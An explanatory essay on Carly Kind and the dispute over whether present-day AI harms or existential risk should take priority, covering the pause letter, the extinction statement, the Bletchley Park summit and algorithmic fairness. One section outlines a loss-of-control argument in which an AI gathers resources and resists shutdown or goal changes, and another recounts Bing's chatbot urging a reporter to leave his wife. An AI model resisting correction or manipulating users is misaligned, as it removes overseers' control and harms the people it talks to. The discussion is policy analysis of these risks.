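# Carly Kind on present-day AI harms and existential risk

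## Carly Kind and the dispute over which AI risks come first

Carly Kind is an Australian human rights lawyer who became Australia's Privacy Commissioner in February 2024. From July 2019 she was the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. Her time there overlapped with a public dispute about which dangers of AI should take priority. Some researchers and campaigners want to focus on the damage existing systems do, such as discrimination and surveillance. Others think the most serious problem is that much more capable systems might one day kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity.

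Kind's career suggests that she is more concerned with present-day harms, but it doesn't establish how she ranks the risks. She was also on leave from the institute for much of 2023, when the argument about extinction reached governments and front pages.

### Career

Kind grew up on Queensland's Gold Coast under the name Carly Nyst. Just Security's *Carly Nyst*, a contributor page from her years as a consultant, also uses that name. Early in her career, she worked at a small law firm on the inquest into the death in custody of an Aboriginal man on Palm Island. She then moved to Switzerland to work as a lawyer at the United Nations. In *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map*, a profile for the news service MLex, Cropp (2024) reported that Kind traced her interest in privacy to entering adult life while governments were expanding surveillance in the name of the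 war on terror.

Kind was legal director of Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance by states and companies. She led its strategic litigation, meaning court cases chosen for their power to change the law. According to Cropp, she helped bring the first case against the British intelligence services for breaching the country's surveillance laws, and the case eventually led to an overhaul of those laws. From 2015 to 2019 she was an independent consultant. In an interview published by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2024) soon after she joined it, Kind said this work included data protection frameworks for UN agencies in West Africa, papers on encryption and hacking, and data ethics guidelines for telecoms companies. She also advised a UN Special Rapporteur in 2018 on a report about AI and freedom of expression.

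Kind took up her post at the Ada Lovelace Institute on 15 July 2019. She began her current five-year term as Australia's Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024. Australia had not had a separate Privacy Commissioner since 2015. The then attorney-general, Dreyfus, presented her appointment in *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments* as part of restoring the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) to the form parliament had intended.

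### The institute she led

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with partners including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and the technology trade body techUK. The foundation committed £5 million over five years, according to its announcement *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. On its page *Our funders*, the institute also thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation, and says its funding supports its independence from government, universities and the private sector. Independence from industry is somewhat relevant to the dispute over AI risks because critics of the talk about extinction often suspect AI companies of encouraging it for their own ends.

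The Ada Lovelace Institute's mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society". The institute ties this to the just distribution of benefits and to imbalances of power in debates about technology, and it holds that people should decide what kind of society they want before they choose technology. This approach treats AI as a sociotechnical system, which includes the people, institutions and power relations around the technology. Someone who takes this approach will tend to ask who gains from a system and who loses. But the mission does not rank risks or rule out work on extinction.

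In her first public statement as director, Kind called the ethical and equitable development of AI and data-driven technologies "the most pressing challenge to individual rights and societal values we face". She pointed to effects already visible in labour markets, healthcare and financial services, but was also hopeful that the technology could help address disease, inequality and climate change. She was comparing AI with other threats to rights and values, not one AI risk with another.

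### Present-day harms, existential risk and "AI safety"

Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and worse working conditions. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini generated biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. These harms have identifiable victims, or at least identifiable outputs, so investigators can measure them and regulators can act on them.

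Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two ways AI could cause extinction. One is through accidents and misuse. Researchers have shown that an AI system built to design medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, and a similar method might yield pathogens worse than natural ones.

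The other route is loss of control, and the reasoning behind it has several steps:

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal that differs from theirs.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gathers resources, so the system has reason to do both.
3. A system that can improve its own abilities may overtake human intelligence quickly.
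4. When people notice the mismatch and try to shut the system down or change its goal, it resists, and by then it is too capable for them to overrule.

A sceptic can reject any one of these steps and conclude that the risk is low, while still worrying about misuse.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In March 2023 that meant GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. The British government focused its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on frontier AI, but present-day harms can come from systems of any size.

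"AI safety" causes more confusion than any of these. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a broad sense of the term that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. They also describe a narrow sense that concerns catastrophe from future, very capable systems. They found that researchers often state the broad definition but work with the narrow one. They argue for the broad definition on practical grounds, because how a field is defined affects which projects get priority and whom governments treat as experts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) adds that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt predictions of existential risk against safety measures in general.

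*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that international reports tend to use "safety" broadly, for the whole range of risks from advanced AI. So when an organisation supports "AI safety", readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether it means preventing biased software or human extinction.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 brought the dispute to a wide audience. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree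 on shared safety protocols, with independent auditing. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on the market.

Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures.

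Critics were only partly right to treat the letter as a document about existential risk. In its best-known passage, questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before questions about nonhuman minds and the loss of control of civilisation. Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction. Nine days later the Future of Life Institute replied to objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which lists discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers as serious harms, and describes present and future problems as "not mutually exclusive". None of this calmed the reaction. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter exposed a budding conflict of identity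 between people worried about AI's existing social effects and people worried about powerful future systems.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, law or institution, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Bengio and Russell signed both appeals.

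In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and industry should confront the risk to human existence while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use. The one-sentence statement that people signed does not mention these immediate problems.

### Three positions that are easy to confuse

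Objections to these appeals tend to mix claims that need different evidence.

**Existential risk is unreal, or too unlikely to plan for.** This is a claim about probability. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes an article that dismissed the danger as "purely hypothetical" and a product of thought experiments at the edges of tech culture. In a 2024 interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she was doubtful because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Answering her requires an argument about how such systems would acquire goals. She also complained in that interview that the focus on extinction draws attention away from more important matters, which is a separate claim that could be true even if she were wrong about superintelligent systems.

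The distraction claim holds that, even if existential risk is real, concern with it takes attention, money or regulation away from present-day harms. A reply in The Conversation to the pause letter made a version of this claim, objecting that the letter passed over current debates about AI in favour of future concerns. Swoboda and colleagues set out the supposed mechanism: talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, shifts companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. This hurts people now only if more attention to existential risk means less for present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though one of them works for the Future of Life Institute.

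Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave a more careful response to the extinction statement. They accepted that recent advances might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but denied that this made it a global priority, because other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously would be able to do any given harm long before an AI could do it alone. They also feared that rules aimed at future rogue systems would entrench the companies whose leaders had signed the statement.

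Both kinds of risk deserve work, and some remedies serve both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms. In a TIME profile, the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone conceded that there are sometimes trade-offs but said that remedies such as oversight, accountability and closer scrutiny of technology companies would help with both. The trade-offs are real at the technical level, where removing bias from a training dataset might do nothing about loss of control. The overlap is greatest in regulation, where an auditor's powers or a liability rule can apply to both discriminatory and dangerous systems.

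Researchers in the two fields have not collaborated much on that common ground. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5 percent of papers supplied more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. They sorted the papers by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both sides, so the fields are separated more by who works with whom than by what people write about. Roytburg and Miller regard the two fields as complementary.

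One person can hold parts of both positions. Lazar and colleagues put present risks first but wanted institutions that would both reduce those risks and prepare society for new ones. Similarly, evidence that Kind gives priority to present-day harms would not show that she thinks extinction is impossible or accepts the distraction claim.

### Who spoke for the institute, and when

On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter, the institute announced that Francine Bennett, a data scientist on its board, would be interim director from May to December while Kind was on leave. The notice, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023), gives no exact handover date, so Kind's period in charge ended around the end of April. Bennett stayed on after December. The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*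 set Kind's departure for February 2024, and that April the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) named Gaia Marcus, a former civil servant, as the next director.

| Date | Event | Who was running the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2019 | Kind takes up her post | Kind |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Kind |
| May 2023 | Interim period begins | Bennett |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Bennett |
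| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Bennett |
| 26 February 2024 | Kind starts as Privacy Commissioner | Bennett |
| June 2024 | New director takes over | Marcus |

Kind kept the title of director until she left, and the foundation's announcement of her departure calls her "Director" and Bennett "interim director" on the same page. A reader who knows only that Kind was director from 2019 to 2024 could easily and mistakenly credit her with whatever the institute published about extinction or the summit. The British Library's *Francine Bennett* notes that Bennett attended Bletchley Park and spoke to the BBC in those months. No public statement by Kind on either the extinction statement or the summit is known.

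Even the institute's publications from before May 2023 are weaker evidence of Kind's views than her own essays and interviews, such as her 2020 essay on ethical AI. She had a large say in its research priorities, but its mission was in place when she arrived and has continued since she left. The Nuffield Foundation's page *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists objectives for 2025–28 that still begin with how AI is affecting people and society. Kind's statements since February 2024 are her own again, but she makes them as a regulator of personal information, a role that gives her many occasions to speak about harmful uses of data and few to speak about human extinction.

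## Her own argument before May 2023: the essay on ethical AI and the ChatGPT debate

Two texts from when Kind led the Ada Lovelace Institute give her views on AI at length. One is an essay from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The other is the transcript of an early 2023 panel where she debated a Microsoft executive, soon after the company added a chatbot to its search engine. In them, she explained why she thinks AI does harm and who ought to control it. She did not discuss human extinction in either, but parts of her explanation are relevant to that risk.

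### Three waves of ethical AI

On 23 August 2020, the technology news site VentureBeat published Kind's essay *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something*. By then she had lost patience with abstract discussion. Earlier that year her institute had hosted a session at the CogX conference called "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels", a title that was only partly a joke. Her essay divides the short history of ethical AI into three waves.

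Philosophers dominated the first wave, which produced 74 sets of ethical principles or guidelines between 2016 and 2019. Kind explains these codes as a reaction to the shocks of 2016. The program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, a champion Go player, and people began to seriously consider whether general AI was within reach. The Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election had also raised alarm about Facebook and Google. Policymakers and developers panicked, she writes, and asked philosophers for standards. The essay mentions general AI only here, as part of the mood that led to the codes. Kind neither dismisses the worry nor complains that it took attention from other issues.

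Kind objected that the codes repeated a handful of concepts and were too general to guide any particular use of AI. She also thought they put ethics ahead of law and neglected systemic injustice and the control of infrastructure. In her view, they avoided what Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, calls "the question of problem framing", because people usually assumed that AI would help with a problem and went straight to asking how to use it well. She argued that these faults left the codes open to the charge of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt voluntary principles to escape regulation. She thought the charge was more credible because technology companies were paying for some of this work.

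The complaint about vagueness is the weakest of these. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, argues that critics often expect principles to settle cases the way rules do. People instead have to weigh principles against each other and then work out standards for their own field, much as they do with a constitution. But this doesn't answer Kind's point about law, because courts usually enforce a constitution, while only the company enforces its own code of ethics.

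Computer scientists led the second wave, trying to build fairness into AI models as a measurable target or a hard constraint. Two findings gave them good reason to try. As Kind summarises it, the Gender Shades study showed that facial recognition software from Microsoft and IBM made more errors on the faces of women and people of colour. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that the tool was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants than White defendants as high risk, and more likely to wrongly rate White defendants as low risk.

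Kind accepted both findings and called the computer scientists' aim admirable. She objected that their work may have narrowed the debate and moved it away from the causes of bias. Their work was also convenient for companies, because if the ethical problem is unrepresentative data, a company can collect more data and call that an investment in ethics. During 2018 Microsoft published principles that began with fairness, Facebook announced a tool called Fairness Flow, and IBM announced one called AI Fairness 360.

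This argument has the same structure as the distraction claim. But Kind was criticizing research on bias, a present-day harm, because she thought the research distracted people from deeper causes of that harm.

### Why a more accurate system can still be wrong to use

Facial recognition is her clearest case. Engineers could respond to Gender Shades by adding more varied faces to the training data until the error rates were equal, but that wouldn't settle what powers the police should have. Kind quotes the legal scholar Julia Powles, who wrote that such fixes help in "perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification" and expose minorities to further harm. People whom the police already watch closely may be worse off when the cameras recognise them reliably. Kind also cites the Court of Appeal's ruling that British police had used facial recognition unlawfully, which she read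 as a call for a new legal framework.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, and ProPublica disagreed even about what "fair" meant. Ratti describes how Northpointe defended the tool using calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica relied on predictive equality, which requires that people who will not reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly rated high-risk, whatever their race.

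These can conflict, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool rates people as high or low risk. It is calibrated because, in each of two groups, 80 percent of the people it rates high risk and 20 percent of those it rates low risk reoffend.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk, do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Rated low risk, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
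| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (about 6%) |

As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and some of the high-risk ratings are wrong, this kind of tool cannot meet both standards, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Kind does not discuss this, but it helps her case, because better engineering won't settle who should bear the errors. She objected that a narrow focus on technical fairness lets people ask whether something works but not "whether it should work". For COMPAS, the second question would be whether courts should score defendants with software at all.

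Her essay appeared days after the grading scandal of August 2020 began. The pandemic had stopped school exams, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The algorithm marked down tens of thousands of school leavers, who protested across the country. Because it relied partly on each school's past results, it could be unjust to a brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record even if it reproduced the usual national spread of grades very well.

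A medical case that Ratti discusses supports Kind in one way and the engineers in another. A widely used algorithm estimated patients' health risks from how much had been spent on their care. It seemed well calibrated across races, but it rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick, because people with poor access to healthcare spend less on it. Researchers had to think about who gets treatment and why to spot the fault, as Kind would want. An engineer could fix it by having the model predict illness instead of spending, which is the kind of technical repair she thought people relied on too much.

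### The turn to power

Kind welcomed a third wave, concerned with power and justice, that had begun to take hold in 2020. She connected it with the Black Lives Matter movement and with researchers who studied particular uses of AI. Its methods were audits, lawsuits, protests and campaigns for moratoria or bans. A Dutch court had shut down an algorithm for detecting fraud, a British government department had stopped using AI to sort visa applications, and Amazon and IBM had voluntarily suspended sales of facial recognition. She also listed issues that the focus on fairness had left out, including the market power of technology companies, working conditions on platforms and the climate impact of training models.

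Google and Apple had designed a decentralised system for warning people that they had been near someone with COVID-19, and Kind credits it with preventing dozens of governments from launching invasive tracing apps. The example is awkward for a movement against concentrated power, because by her account a technical design from two of the world's most powerful companies protected people from their own governments. It is still consistent with her argument, because she objected to relying on technical changes alone.

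Kind wrote that the third wave "supersedes" the other two. Ratti instead treats the varieties of AI ethics as different jobs. Some people compare what a system does with society's existing moral commitments, others build those commitments into the system, and others study how AI and human practices change each other. He is inclined to see the first two as a division of labour. His account describes the field better than a series of waves, since people still write principles and work on fairness measures. He also groups the growing interest in safety with the work on principles, as a version of the old duty to do no harm.

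Some later writers on AI ethics also describe three waves, but theirs begin with speculation about superintelligence. In their account, work on bias and opaque models came next, partly because ethicists found the speculation irrelevant or distracting, and then came the study of wider social and environmental structures. Kind's essay ends in much the same place, but it doesn't get there by rejecting existential risk. She faulted the early codes for being vague and having no force, a complaint that would apply equally to a vague code on extinction.

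### The Chatham House panel

By early 2023 Kind was arguing about ChatGPT, a product that millions of people had heard of. The Chatham House panel, published as *Who Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, probably took place on 27 February, about three weeks before the pause letter. Sidley Austin's event listing, *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives that date for a Chatham House members' event held with the law firm and Microsoft. The listing has a different title and names no speakers, but a Sidley Austin lawyer asked a question at the panel, and the speakers described Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a few weeks old.

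In their notice, the organisers complained that "alarmist" discussion of AI risked drawing attention away from critical societal and legal risks. This is close to the distraction claim, but Kind made no such claim that night.

The other speakers were Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. The chair was John Thornhill of the Financial Times, who was also on the board of Kind's institute. Brill began with the benefits of large language models, such as drafting reports, helping doctors with puzzling symptoms and writing code. Kind replied that this sounded like work in an interesting research lab on a tool that did impressive things, was often wrong and harmed the climate. But the companies had already released it. She wanted to know what process should take a technology from research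 to deployment, and when the public and regulators would get a say.

Kind called AI companies' approach "permanent beta". A beta is an unfinished product that a company releases to users so that it can learn from their experience. In her view, the companies were in effect experimenting on people and justifying it by saying they needed the feedback. She asked whether this was safe and good for society.

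Brill denied that Microsoft had released Bing "into the wild", saying it had first gone to a limited number of technologists and reporters. One of them, Kevin Roose of the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", and it tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Microsoft had prepared for misinformation and bias but not for this, and responded by limiting conversations to about six queries. Brill compared the process to the way drug companies test medicines and keep learning about them after launch.

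Brill was right that outsiders will find faults that a company's own staff miss. But her comparison with medicines supports Kind's argument more than Microsoft's. A drug company can't decide on its own that a medicine is ready for sale, whereas Microsoft wrote its own standard, did its own assessment and chose when to launch. Brill said Microsoft had long called for regulation and had to govern itself in the meantime. Kind called Microsoft one of the best companies at self-regulation, but she thought some decisions should not be left to companies, however well they behaved.

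Her main example was healthcare, which she described as a sociotechnical system that a new tool can change in ways that have little to do with the tool's technical abilities. A chatbot that summarises research for doctors may alter what counts as expertise and what medical students need to learn. Brill answered that the doctor would still be responsible for the diagnosis. That settles who is to blame for a mistake, but not how medicine might change. Kind also said that politicians should decide whether to use AI to make up for a shortage of money in schools, because politics is how societies make trade-offs.

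Almond was more comfortable with existing law. He said regulators mostly govern how a technology is used, not the technology itself, so many of their frameworks should still work. But his own example shows the drawback of waiting. His office had fined Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting pictures of people from the web to build a facial recognition database, and both his office and its Australian counterpart, which Kind would join a year later, had ordered the company to delete data. By then the company had built the database and sold the technology to police forces. Almond did accept that a regulator might need to authorise a system in advance in fields such as medicine.

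Kind's worry about misinformation was more tentative. She suggested seeing chatbots as a new era of the internet, with more intermediaries between people and information. Someone who used to read Wikipedia might now ask a chatbot to summarise it. She said intermediaries had already contributed to disinformation and other online harms, and asked whether new ones might worsen these harms and concentrate power in new hands. Brill had noted that Bing cites its sources. This helps people who follow the links, but Thornhill had just pointed out that people tend to trust whatever a computer tells them.

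Readers could mistake two moments in the transcript for evidence of Kind's opinion of existential risk. In the first, she said it was "a mistake to get distracted" while discussing the "latest and greatest innovation". The wording is a little garbled, but she went on to say that other companies would soon follow Microsoft, so she was evidently warning the panel not to fixate on one product. Later, an audience member asked when AI would become conscious. Thornhill turned to Kind, who said the question was definitely for Brill, and Brill said she didn't expect it any time soon. Neither answer implies a view on existential risk, because the argument for loss of control depends on a system's goals and abilities, and a system could have both without being conscious.

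At the end of the debate, Thornhill asked each speaker for one thing that would increase the opportunities and reduce the risks. Kind said she was trying to be provocative, and proposed treating AI as "a new natural resource that we've just unearthed". People could then ask how to govern it across borders in the public interest, and consider public participation, taxation and the redistribution of benefits. This follows from her earlier remark that companies had built the technology on data that everyone had generated. If AI resembles a natural resource, the public has a claim to some of the proceeds and a say in who may extract it. The analogy is less useful for thinking about loss of control, because natural resources don't pursue goals.

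### Would public control before release also reduce existential risk?

Measures against present-day harms could also reduce existential risk to some extent. A regulator that can stop a company from releasing a chatbot because it misleads patients could also stop the release of a model that helps people make pathogens. Lawsuits generally come after the damage, so they are useless against extinction, but the moratoria and bans that Kind supported in 2020 can come before it. Kind also insisted on asking whether a system should exist, and the Future of Life Institute asked a somewhat similar question in the pause letter when it asked whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might replace people.

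The overlap is smaller for loss of control. A very capable system might do damage while its developers are training it or using it privately, before there is a release to block, which is why the pause letter was aimed at training. Kind described a process running "from research to deployment", which could include training, but she didn't say how early outsiders should be able to intervene.

According to Kind, the people her institute consulted wanted AI in healthcare and were less interested in it for education. They wanted independent checks that it was accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Members of the public are well placed to say whether they want AI in schools, but they can't tell whether a model would resist being switched off. A regulator would also struggle to tell without expert staff and access to the model. Almond said that nobody is likely to know more about a system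 than the organisation that developed it. This is a problem for outside control of AI, whichever risk it is meant to address.

Even with the right powers, a regulator that starts from documented harms may spend all its time on them. Most research on how the two concerns compete addresses the opposite worry, that existential risk distracts from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true, because what individuals worry about may have little effect on what institutions fund or regulate. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention to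 immediate problems has in some cases grown alongside discussion of existential risk. None of this shows whether an approach like Kind's would leave too little time for future dangers.

### The weeks after the pause letter

Kind was still running the institute when the pause letter came out but, unlike some other researchers, is not known to have commented on it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one critic said that AI could make serious risks worse without reaching human-level intelligence, and that important non-existential risks lacked "Hollywood-level attention". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied, in line with its FAQ, that both kinds of risk matter. Kind might have agreed with either or both.

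Her institute criticised the British government's white paper on AI regulation, which proposed to leave the job to existing regulators. According to ETCentric's *Concerned Thought Leaders Call for Pause on AI Movement*, the institute said the plan had significant gaps and was "underpowered relative to the urgency and scale of the challenge". The criticism appeared in coverage of the pause letter, but it was about the white paper and came from the institute, not from Kind personally.

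She spoke about the white paper on 19 April, in one of the introductory talks at a parliamentary group's roundtable. Policy Connect (2023), which organised the event, said it took place amid "a daily diet of commentary on AI advances and risks". The pause letter may well have come up, but the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they hear but not to say who said it.

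## The extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit: what her institute said in her absence

Francine Bennett was running the Ada Lovelace Institute when AI scientists and executives signed the extinction statement, and when the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. She, Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, made most of the institute's public arguments about present-day harms and existential risk in those months. They wanted governments to deal with every kind of harm from AI and thought the summit spent too much time on the most extreme kinds. None of them claimed to speak for Kind personally.

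### The July 2023 report

By July the government had announced the summit and committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce that would research AI safety. Foundation models are systems such as GPT-4 that companies can build many different products on. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), written with contributions from Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve, Davies welcomed both plans but asked ministers to define safety broadly.

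Davies noted that some commentators warned of existential risk and others condemned the warnings as baseless. He sided with neither, though a shorter Ada Lovelace Institute briefing suggests some scepticism by referring to "putative" existential risks. He thought the quarrel obscured a "more reassuring conclusion", that the solutions to both kinds of risk would come from the same institutional capabilities. The main one was regulators' ability to look "upstream" at the companies that develop AI.

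British regulators mostly examine a technology when someone sells or uses it. If GPT-4 has a fault, products built on it may inherit that fault, and a regulator with power only over the firms selling those products can't fix it. Davies therefore wanted regulators to have powers over developers before any harm occurred. Developers would have to disclose information about their training data and internal audits, and might have to tell the government when they began a large training run. He also suggested that the government monitor the use of computing power and keep a public record of AI failures.

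Davies was right that the remedies overlap, but they do so only partly. Notice of a large training run could warn the government about a dangerous model before its release, as people worried about loss of control want. It would do little for someone denied a loan by a faulty system. Davies proposed an AI ombudsman to help such people, but an ombudsman would not help prevent extinction.

### The dispute over the summit's scope

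In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, published on 7 September, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) asked the government to adopt a definition of AI safety that covered four groups of harm.

| Group | How the harm arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A system fails or does something unexpected | Self-driving car crashes; discrimination in sifting job applications |
| Misuse | Someone uses a system maliciously | Misinformation made with ChatGPT or Midjourney |
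| Supply chain | Companies do damage while developing AI | Poor labour practices; environmental damage; improper use of personal data |
| Structural | AI changes social, political or economic systems | Concentrated markets; the combined effect of misinformation on democracy |

Existential risk is not a separate group, but it would fit into these. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would be misusing it, and loss of control would be an extreme case of a system doing something unexpected. But Davies and Birtwistle gave only familiar examples, and listed existential risk, along with mass unemployment, among harms that are "difficult or impossible to prove".

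They made a version of the distraction claim, writing that if governments defined safety mainly by extreme risks, all existing AI systems would fall outside international governance, and discussion and resources would go only to "challenges that remain speculative". They also thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation, because there is no agreed test for which models qualify, the frontier keeps moving, and an old system can do unexpected harm in a new setting. They did not object to including extreme risks, only to leaving out other harms. They said the choice "need not be a zero-sum game", since testing before release and holding developers accountable would help with many risks.

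The government said that it didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, but that existing international processes and national rules were better places to handle them. This division is sensible in principle, because an engineered pathogen crosses borders, while a British regulator can deal with a British employer's biased software. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness.

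In the week of the summit, Birtwistle told PoliticsHome (*Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*) that the plans had started with existential risk and biosecurity and had since widened to include misinformation. He still thought the summit was largely about "models that don't exist yet and capabilities that those models don't yet have", but he also called it a major opportunity to seek international consensus. More than 100 civil society organisations were harsher, signing a letter that called the summit a missed opportunity.

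Birtwistle didn't want ministers to wait for more research, because over a decade of it had already documented AI's effects. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, he argued that if AI was going to be as transformational as the government said, the government should govern it like other technologies of that importance, and start now. He wanted companies to take responsibility for all harms, "not just those at the frontier".

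Nicole Wheeler, who researches biosecurity at the University of Birmingham, defended the summit's focus in the same collection. She said two days could not cover everything, and the organisers had chosen problems that had emerged suddenly, had received little attention and needed countries to act together. She also pointed out that nobody can remedy harms on that scale. But she shared some of the institute's concern about the word "frontier", because rules for frontier models might miss harmful models already in use, and governments might relax restrictions on a model as soon as a better one appeared.

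### Bennett and Bengio at Chatham House

A week before the summit, Bennett joined a panel at Chatham House with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Bengio said nobody knew how to build an AI system that would reliably behave as intended. He also expected AI to match the best programmers, perhaps within a few years, which would threaten cybersecurity. He wanted governments to register the largest models, track the computing power companies use to train them, and withdraw permission for unsafe systems.

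Bennett called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". If governments thought only about the frontier, she said, they might forget the algorithms already in people's lives and put off improvements to national regulation they knew how to make. But she thought she and Bengio probably wanted many of the same outcomes. When the chair asked whether frontier risks and everyday risks needed separate processes, Bennett said they didn't, because the risks were "very intertwined".

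Bengio and Bennett seem to have agreed more about policy than about what "safety" means. Bengio said that no international organisation had been paying attention to safety, although some had studied discrimination and other current harms. Bennett considered those harms safety problems too. If Bengio was right about the international organisations, the summit was addressing a subject they had neglected.

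The domestic half of the government's plan was harder to defend. Katie O'Donovan, Google UK's director of public policy, said British regulators were already thinking about the broader risks. Bennett had said they probably weren't yet capable of regulating algorithms in their own fields. A summit on frontier AI would do little harm to people already affected by AI if O'Donovan was right, but more if Bennett was. The institute had some evidence for Bennett's view. It had asked the law firm AWO to consider a hypothetical chatbot that gave benefits advice for the Department for Work and Pensions, and AWO thought a regulator was very unlikely to prevent harm from it.

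An audience member asked what the one big risk was, comparable to planes falling out of the sky. Bennett doubted that even older technologies had just one. People don't want cars to crash, she said, but they also want low emissions, good seat belts and rules about parking. The comparison describes most AI harms well but fits loss of control less well. People made roads safer by learning from accidents, whereas Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

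### Proposals for the AI Safety Institute

The government also created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), seven other countries set up similar bodies in the following two years, but only the British one was well resourced.

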